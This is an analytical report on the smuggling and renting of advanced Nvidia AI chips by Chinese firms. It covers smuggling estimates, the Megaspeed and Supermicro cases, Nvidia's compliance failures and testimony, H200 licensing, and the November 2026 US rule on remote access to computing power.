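| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
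| Epoch AI | 2024 | H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | Chips named in contracts | 56 | None (a count) |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | Value of traced shipments | $13.4 million | None (a count) |

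CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that smuggling grew almost fivefold in a year. Epoch AI's total includes 2024, and it measures computing power, while CNAS counts chips. A B200, the Nvidia chip that smugglers' customers most wanted in 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100s. The two groups also made different assumptions.

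Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025 and that their computing power tripled. This growth is uncertain because the estimate depends partly on the two large cases and on the assumption that the H20 restrictions brought in bigger sellers, and because the intervals for the two years overlap a good deal. None of these models covers smuggling in 2026.

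Analysts also disagree on how to convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, reasoning that smugglers choose the best chips. Epoch AI converted the same estimate to about 103,000 because CNAS had assumed that a third of the chips were older A100s.

The three models roughly agree, but they are not independent. Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's resale method, ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 total, and all three depend on the same few press investigations. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Supermicro news. ChinaTalk's analyst says he would be shocked if his estimate of China's total computing power were accurate to much better than a factor of ten. Smuggling contributes much of that uncertainty.

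The smuggling totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together account for almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia says the amount of smuggling is negligible. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, though it could not tell where the chips physically were. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson's response that recent court cases showed diversion of "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products. Nvidia called this "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power, and said tens of millions of its processors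 were in use in approved countries.

Nvidia's percentage is plausible as a share of its worldwide sales. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. But the controls are meant to limit what China has, and smuggling is larger relative to China's supply. Half of one percent of 20 million processors is 100,000. With the same mix of models as in the Supermicro case, that would be about 176,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of what Epoch AI estimates China has bought legally or made itself. The chips in all the alleged cases together come to about a quarter of that supply.

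The "drop in the bucket" description holds if one counts only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China. Those servers would be roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 2–3% of the legal and domestic supply. Counting only them means ignoring the rest of the indictment and assuming that almost no one else smuggled chips successfully.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. By 2 December 2026, TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) was reporting that he had conceded that smuggling had occurred. The next day he told the Senate Banking Committee, as quoted in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to Mediafax's *Cum folosesc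 firmele chineze cipurile Nvidia fără să le cumpere*, he said in his written statement that Nvidia had sold no banned chips to any customer it believed was sending them to China. His admission confirms that smuggling happens but does not indicate how many chips are involved.

Stronger objections to the models are that Epoch AI's detection rate comes from other kinds of crime, and that the sales per seller in CNAS's model are mostly well above the average in the press reports. ChinaTalk also points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so some of them may be less useful than their specifications suggest. These are good reasons to distrust the medians, but they cast less doubt on the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which is close to the total of the cases already alleged. The true figure could be far below 290,000 only if most of the chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed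 cases ended up outside China and little other smuggling escaped notice.

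## What smuggling cases show about companies' own checks

The cases behind those estimates also help explain how chips got past the companies that sold them. Court papers and congressional inquiries describe what sellers knew about their buyers and who inspected the machines after delivery.

Smuggling cases are a poor guide to how well companies' checks work overall. When a salesperson turns away a suspicious buyer, there is usually no court case, so prosecutions don't show how many attempts companies stop. They also don't show which kind of failure is most common, because American investigators more easily find schemes that left documents or suspects in the United States. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026. That number depends on how hard investigators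 were looking as well as on how much smuggling there was. A company that appears in none of the cases may have excellent checks or may not have been caught. Most of the accounts below are still allegations.

### Buyers who hid the real customer

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export. The owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say others in the network bought chips through intermediaries, who claimed to be supplying customers in the United States or in permitted countries. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company. A seller who believes its chips are staying in the country sees no export to check, but it could still have asked whether the buyer had any plausible use for so many chips.

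Prosecutors in Singapore describe a longer chain of sales. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Aperia International sold 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware inside to two companies. They placed 41 separate orders over about nine months, starting in May 2024. The average purchase was about 22 servers, an ordinary order for a data center. The prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia, and have charged five people and six companies so far. The manufacturers took no part in these sales, so even careful checks on their own customers might not have revealed them.

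The law gives manufacturers limited reason to check who their buyers sell to. In 2024, Baptista, Potkin and Cherney reported in *Exclusive-China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* that ten Chinese institutions had obtained restricted chips inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. The sellers were 11 little-known Chinese retailers, some of which may have been clearing old stock. Daniel Gerkin, an export lawyer, told the reporters that chips could reach China without the manufacturer's knowledge, and that the government would find it hard to act against a manufacturer that had done sufficient due diligence. If checking the first buyer is enough to protect a manufacturer legally, it has little to gain from finding out who that buyer sells to, and it may learn something that obliges it to stop selling.

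Front companies have also deceived a chip manufacturer. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needed a license to make AI chips for it. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

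American officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies, enough for about a million of its two-die AI chips if none were lost in assembly. Even if each chip did only half the work of an H100, a million of them would supply about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. So one foundry's failure to identify its real customer may have mattered nearly as much as all the server smuggling.

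TSMC had better information than a server distributor usually does, because it had the design. It could see that it was making a large, advanced processor, but it didn't know who the final user was. BIS's January 2025 due diligence rule makes use of foundries' knowledge of the design. It requires them to presume that a chip made with advanced processes is controlled unless there is good evidence that it isn't, so an unknown designer's claim that the chip is harmless is no longer enough.

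### Employees and staged inspections

When a seller can't trust the paperwork, it can send someone to inspect the machines, but the Supermicro indictment of March 2026 alleges that this check also failed. Prosecutors say that a single intermediary bought the $2.5 billion of servers, that about $510 million of them went to China, and that people in the scheme showed inspectors dummy machines to hide that the real ones were missing. The indictment charges individuals, including employees, but not Supermicro itself.

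An inspector who only counts casings will count a dummy as a server. Dummies are much harder to pass off if the inspector can switch on each machine and read the serial numbers electronically from its chips, but this takes longer and needs the customer's cooperation. Whatever the method, a customer who is warned in advance can deceive the inspector more easily.

Employees who take part in smuggling can do more damage than a dishonest buyer, because they know what the compliance department will ask and can help prepare the answers. Their involvement also makes it harder to judge the employer. An indictment of individuals does not establish whether the company had sensible rules that its staff worked to defeat, or weak rules and managers who were pleased with the sales.

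Taiwanese authorities also pursued several smuggling cases in 2026 and detained an Nvidia employee in one of them. Taiwanese courts can order detention before any charge, so the detention does not establish that the employee is guilty or that Nvidia knew what the employee was doing. Still, suspicion about insiders now extends beyond a server maker to the chip designer. In October 2026, US authorities made an arrest in California in a case involving about $300 million of servers. It is too early in that case to say which company's check failed, or whether any check would have caught the scheme.

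### Megaspeed's purchases and the first inspections

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia processors than its sites held. Nvidia and the US government both inspected the company and had suspicions about it, but two years later neither had publicly accounted for all its chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not been charged.

In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm backed by state investors. Megaspeed later separated from 7Road. Its ownership mattered because of the headquarters test. By June 2024, Megaspeed had committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year. That month its head, Alice Huang, attended a party in Taipei with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation).

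Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* summarizes internal documents from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters obtained. The documents record $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, some of them with a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but contain no evidence that hardware went to China. Enormous orders from an unknown company are an obvious warning sign, but these also had an innocent explanation, because Chinese firms wanted to rent computing power abroad and Megaspeed could have been buying chips to serve them.

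In September 2024, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia to look into the size of its purchases. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic-language account of New York Times reporting, Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They shared their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

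Nvidia therefore had a government warning about the customer by late 2024 or soon after. Jensen Huang's claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion may have been defensible if he meant confirmed cases, since officials had raised a suspicion without proof. His claim was still much more reassuring than what officials had told his company, though he may not have been told about the warning.

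Commerce investigators asked Nvidia that same month for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list.

Jensen Huang gave the Senate a reason for the no-sale decision in December 2026. He said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* also reports his explanation that data centers often keep new computers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up. Unopened boxes are therefore weak evidence of smuggling, while a refusal to let the supplier look inside them is much stronger evidence. Unopened boxes do make smuggling easy to hide, because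 the equipment is already packed for shipping and removing it causes no outage that anyone would notice.

### The no-sale decision and the Entity List

Nvidia's decision was private, and Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List for another 17 months. Until then, a distributor or server maker that checked Megaspeed against the government's public lists would have found nothing. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Biden administration official, claims that Megaspeed continued to buy chips after June 2025. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a partisan news site, quotes him and reports that he also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. Neither Nvidia nor Commerce has published the sales records that would confirm or refute his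 claim.

The government was at least partly to blame for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that the decision was Commerce's. He also sharply criticized Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client and whether it had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Bessent was defending an administration under criticism, and both he and Commerce had reasons to blame others.

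In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the Megaspeed investigation. He asked whether BIS had been involved when Singaporean police questioned Alice Huang and stopped her from leaving the country, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Hindustan Times, *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. BIS had not been involved. A supplier has legitimate reasons to ask about an investigation into its customer, but a call from such a powerful company can also put pressure on investigators. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the case.

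Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed site earlier in 2026 after the FBI asked for help in tracing chips. A senior official told The Straits Times that the police found server racks, apparently still packed, but no processors (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official, who spoke anonymously, also alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. The police have not confirmed this. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country.

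On 29 October 2026, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Bloomberg reported the gap of about 50,000 chips less than two weeks later. Both could be true, because a count of installed processors would miss any that the customer bought and never installed, and those are the ones an inspector should worry about. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory, but it has not disclosed how many processors it owns.

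### The chief executive's undisclosed relationship

In late October and early November 2026, American newspapers reported that Jensen Huang had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, who Megaspeed says left the company in August 2025. They also reported that US intelligence suspected China's Ministry of State Security of recruiting her. China calls the accusation groundless. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, US officials disagree about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy.

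Jensen Huang admitted to employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he resigned four days later. On 17 November, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump intervened and senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no risk to national security, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia is still conducting an independent investigation into whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted him.

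He told senators that he had not reported the relationship to the board or the government. Nvidia's directors therefore could not remove him from decisions about Megaspeed or ask someone else to review them. This is a conflict of interest whether or not Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. No public evidence shows that he used his position to protect Megaspeed, and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to it is some evidence that he did not. Counter-intelligence officers would also worry about what an adversary could learn or extort through the relationship, even if he never meant to disclose anything. Lawmakers say he told them that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his devices in China at least once.

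Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on the day Jensen Huang returned. McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips because Commerce left out the designation that extends a listing to more products made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers him persuasively on the chips that matter most, noting that the foreign direct product rules already cover advanced AI chips and that BIS will presume against granting a license to a listed company.

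### A server rack in Shanghai

Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed machines with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center tied to Alice Huang. One was a GB300 NVL72, a type of system that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had once said was too big to smuggle. The rack holds 72 processors, stands two meters high and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

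Reporters found the rack through a lender's filings, not through an inspection. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the filings included its serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought it.

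Gigabyte then traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said it had obtained the required export permits and made the buyer sign an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation. By its own account, the company completed the checks on its buyer but did not know where the rack was until journalists told it.

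The delivery came months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Gigabyte has not named the Malaysian buyer, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted the machines. People linked to Megaspeed may have found another supplier, in which case a ban on one named company did little. Or the Shanghai firms may have bought the rack through an unrelated smuggler.

### The testimony of 1 to 3 December

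Jensen Huang answered questions from House leaders behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. CBS News published his opening statement (*Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*), but accounts of his answers come mainly from lawmakers, some of whom were seeking tighter controls.

In that statement he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted no chips to China. He also said he did not believe that Alice Huang was a spy or that he had ever given her sensitive information. His denial that Nvidia had sold to any customer it believed was diverting chips does not rule out knowledge in the legal sense, which a company can have without believing that its customer is a smuggler.

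Lawmakers complained that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, mostly told a House hearing he did not know or could not recall. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why the sales had stopped. Although the head of a company as large as Nvidia might reasonably leave such details to others, Huang had publicly vouched for a count of Megaspeed's chips five weeks earlier.

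He told the lawmakers that Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. Teter testified under oath the next day that he was not, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge". Meeks also said that Teter lacked complete oversight of customer relationships and had been absent from some of chief executive Jensen Huang's negotiations with customers, according to Business Standard's *'Alarming cluelessness': US lawmaker slams Nvidia lawyer over China probe*. If so, Huang relied on Teter to judge customers but knew things about them that Teter did not.

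Jensen Huang conceded at the public Senate hearing on 3 December that smuggling had occurred, and placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers’ customers’ customer". That description fits the Singaporean charges and the Shanghai rack reasonably well, but Megaspeed less well, since Nvidia knew the company, inspected it and had its own reasons for suspicion. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating.

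The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) cites a person familiar with them as saying that the company was cooperating and that investigators did not view it as a target. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December.

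### Sales incentives and Nvidia's new compliance posts

A compliance officer who stops a sale immediately costs the company money to avoid a penalty that may never come. The larger the customer, the harder it is to stop the sale. Megaspeed's orders ran to billions of dollars, and Supermicro's alleged intermediary bought on a similar scale. But the evidence that revenue influenced the checks is circumstantial. Nvidia eventually gave up its largest customer in Southeast Asia, though only after Commerce had asked for its records.

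On 17 November, while Jensen Huang was out of office, Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. The committee has three directors, meets at least quarterly, and can consult outside experts. Nvidia's existing trade compliance and national security teams report to it, so the company did have people working on compliance, despite the confusion about who led them.

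On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer responsible for export controls, and a vice president to lead a national security team of people with government experience. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and said that foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking software, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*. Putting one officer in charge would answer Meeks's complaint. Site checks could still fail as they did at Megaspeed unless Nvidia insists on opening every box and stops supplying customers who refuse.

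The reporting lines are less reassuring, because an officer who wanted to stop a sale to a customer close to the chief executive would have to challenge their own boss. Nvidia first said that the compliance chief would report to a board committee, then changed this to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. Direct access to the board helps only if the officer is willing to use it and the directors know about the conflict, and in Megaspeed's case the directors did not know.

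Even with the new posts, any suspicions Nvidia has about a customer stay within the company. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them, so that local authorities can check where the chips go.

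## Licensed sales and rented computing power

Chinese companies can also use American chips legally. A few have permission to buy them, and many rent computing power from data centers abroad. If a Chinese company trains a model on legally rented chips in Malaysia, that doesn't show that the seller's checks were careless, because no rule required the seller to prevent it. License records and data-center figures help distinguish legally obtained computing power from computing power obtained by evading the rules.

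### The conditions on H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached conditions to the H200 sales it began considering in January 2026. Exporters may send China and Macau at most half as many of each chip as they ship to customers in the United States. They must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The US government takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

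The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claimed, but not who uses it later. BIS depends largely on the Chinese buyer for that information. BIS says it will routinely check exporters' certifications, but this will be difficult if Chinese law limits its inquiries as much as reports suggest.

BIS relaxed its policy only for chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. By default, it still denies licenses to send the same chips to Chinese companies' branches elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, could hope to receive H200s in Hangzhou but not in Singapore, where renting computing power remained easier.

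### Chips approved and chips delivered

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license records, which the government rarely releases. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved about 880,000, roughly a quarter. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing.

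The 3.4 million may overstate what Chinese companies wanted, because some applied for chips from two suppliers. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that Tencent's approvals were split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had approval for about 75,000 chips from each. The 75,000 figure recurs often enough to suggest a limit on what each buyer could get from each supplier.

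If the approved chips were all H200s or AMD's comparable MI325X, they would supply at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. Under the 50% limit, exporters could ship all of them only after sending about 1.76 million of the same chips to American customers.

Hardly any of the licensed chips seem to have arrived in China. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), about ten companies were cleared to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur says the large orders in the committee's records are still marked "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

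Part of the reason is that Beijing discouraged its AI developers from buying the H200, to help Chinese chip makers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a wider policy of seeking self-reliance and restricting foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms become more capable. No published figures separate the sales Beijing prevented from those that fell through because of the American conditions.

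The H200 approvals therefore show how much computing power Washington was willing to sell, but they account for very little of what Chinese companies have and cannot have contributed much to Chinese AI so far. Critics can still fairly object to the decision to approve the sales. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the Megaspeed listing, told reporters it was "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list accounted for more than 30% of the approved chips.

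### Why renting was legal

BIS first said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power is not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The headquarters test of October 2023 covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, but as National Law Review points out, BIS did not expressly say whether that included chips a foreign data center bought to rent to such an entity. A Malaysian company could apparently buy H100s without a license and rent them to a Chinese company.

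In May 2025, BIS discouraged some of this business without banning it. It warned that supplying chips to a data center that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Sellers had to resolve that concern before shipping, but training for ordinary commercial purposes could continue.

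In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the headquarters test still applied and told "bona fide operators of data centers" that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS did not define the quoted phrase.

BIS now interprets its earlier rules more strictly. In the November 2026 rule, it maintains that the 2023 requirement already covered chips for any data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, meaning that it had more than half of the computing power. The rule also encourages companies to report past violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centers contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it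 needed the legislation, and that the bill has not become law. If BIS is right, some rentals that looked legal were violations, but its own published advice had made that hard to see.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Data-center capacity usually means electrical power, and some of that power runs websites, storage and other services that don't need AI chips.

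Malaysia's data centers drew 850 megawatts in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. If Johor had used all of that power and Chinese tenants had used their 65% share entirely for H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, they would have had about 390,000 chips. Both assumptions make this estimate too high, but newer chips do more work per watt, and Chinese companies also rent in other countries.

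Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together supply almost half of China's AI computing power, which suggests a similar quantity of rented chips. If he counted smuggled chips as Epoch AI does, the rented ones would total between 300,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents. Renting would then supply less computing power than smuggling but far more than licensed H200 sales. Both calculations are estimates, and nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent.

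Planned construction is a worse guide than electricity use. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, more than three times the power its data centers used in 2025. He also named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google, so not all of the rental business goes to little-known companies in Southeast Asia.

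### What a data center can learn about a customer

A cloud company knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can look up the customer's owners, although a newly created company or a stand-in shareholder may conceal them. It usually can't tell what the chips are computing, because customers keep their data and models private. Thousands of chips running together at a steady rate for weeks suggest that the customer is training a model, but the cloud company still can't tell what the model is for. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity knows even less, because its tenant owns the servers and deals with the users.

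Sometimes the customer's identity and purpose are fairly clear. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry responded that Malaysian law did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions, as long as they did not help anyone evade export controls. A data center might therefore have had no legal reason to turn the engineers away, even if it knew exactly who they were.

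Data centers also have a lot to lose by turning such customers away. After the November rule, S&P warned that falling rents, departing customers and extra investment would probably make it harder for operators in Johor to repay their debts, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026).

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS announced its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if they know that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center already has the chips, its operator needs permission before beginning to rent out that much computing power to such customers. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve large rentals.

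A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several of its own buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. The link can be digital, so the sites may be in different countries.

The seller must get records of the data center's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. In the smuggling cases, a manufacturer had little to gain from asking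 about its customer's customers, but under this rule it can be in violation if it doesn't ask.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is more serious for a company that plans to expand than for one that has all the chips it wants. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift.

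BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. The supplier must report the arrangement, and systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify. Katten found that this exemption contradicts BIS's introduction to the rule, where BIS wrote that data centers serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days. The exemption is also hard to enforce, because a data center operator that can't see what its customer is computing has to trust the customer's description of the work.

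Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license even if no Chinese customer is involved. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports naming the parties, chips and quantities, according to National Law Review. An American-owned data center in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a license for Malaysia, but it still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, except for those going to preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

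BIS has also warned foreign governments that it may consider import restrictions or new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

### What 12 million TPP can do

A customer exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, which have a combined peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their peak, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). That is roughly a tenth of the approximately 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

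Developers now get more from each operation than OpenAI did in 2022, so a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4 can produce a better model than it could then. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, they would cut it about eightyfold over four years. A customer just below the threshold who knew those methods could train a model better than GPT-4, though still well short of today's best. The threshold limits how many chips a customer uses at once but not for how long, so renting them for a year would allow four times as many operations. TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, so a customer who trains with 8-bit numbers can do up to twice as many.

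BIS's stated aim is to make it harder for companies in countries of concern "to train advanced SI models" (rule quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A limit of about 750 H100s suits that aim fairly well, but it does very little to stop anyone from running a finished model for a small group of hackers, because that takes only a few chips.

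### Ways around the threshold

Ten unconnected providers could each rent 757 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it 7,570 without any provider crossing the threshold. The company could use them for separate experiments or to answer its users' questions. Training one large model on them would be much harder, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connections between distant sites are slow. If the company joined the sites into one system, BIS might treat them as linked, but each provider would see only its own share. Sellers must collect a data center's records on its customers, but nobody has to add up what one customer rents from different providers.

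Lawyers also read the threshold differently. WilmerHale adds up all the computing power a data center provides to companies covered by the rule, while Katten advises operators to track it separately for each customer group. On Katten's reading, a single data center could provide ten unrelated Chinese companies with 757 H100s each. BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027 and could settle the question then.

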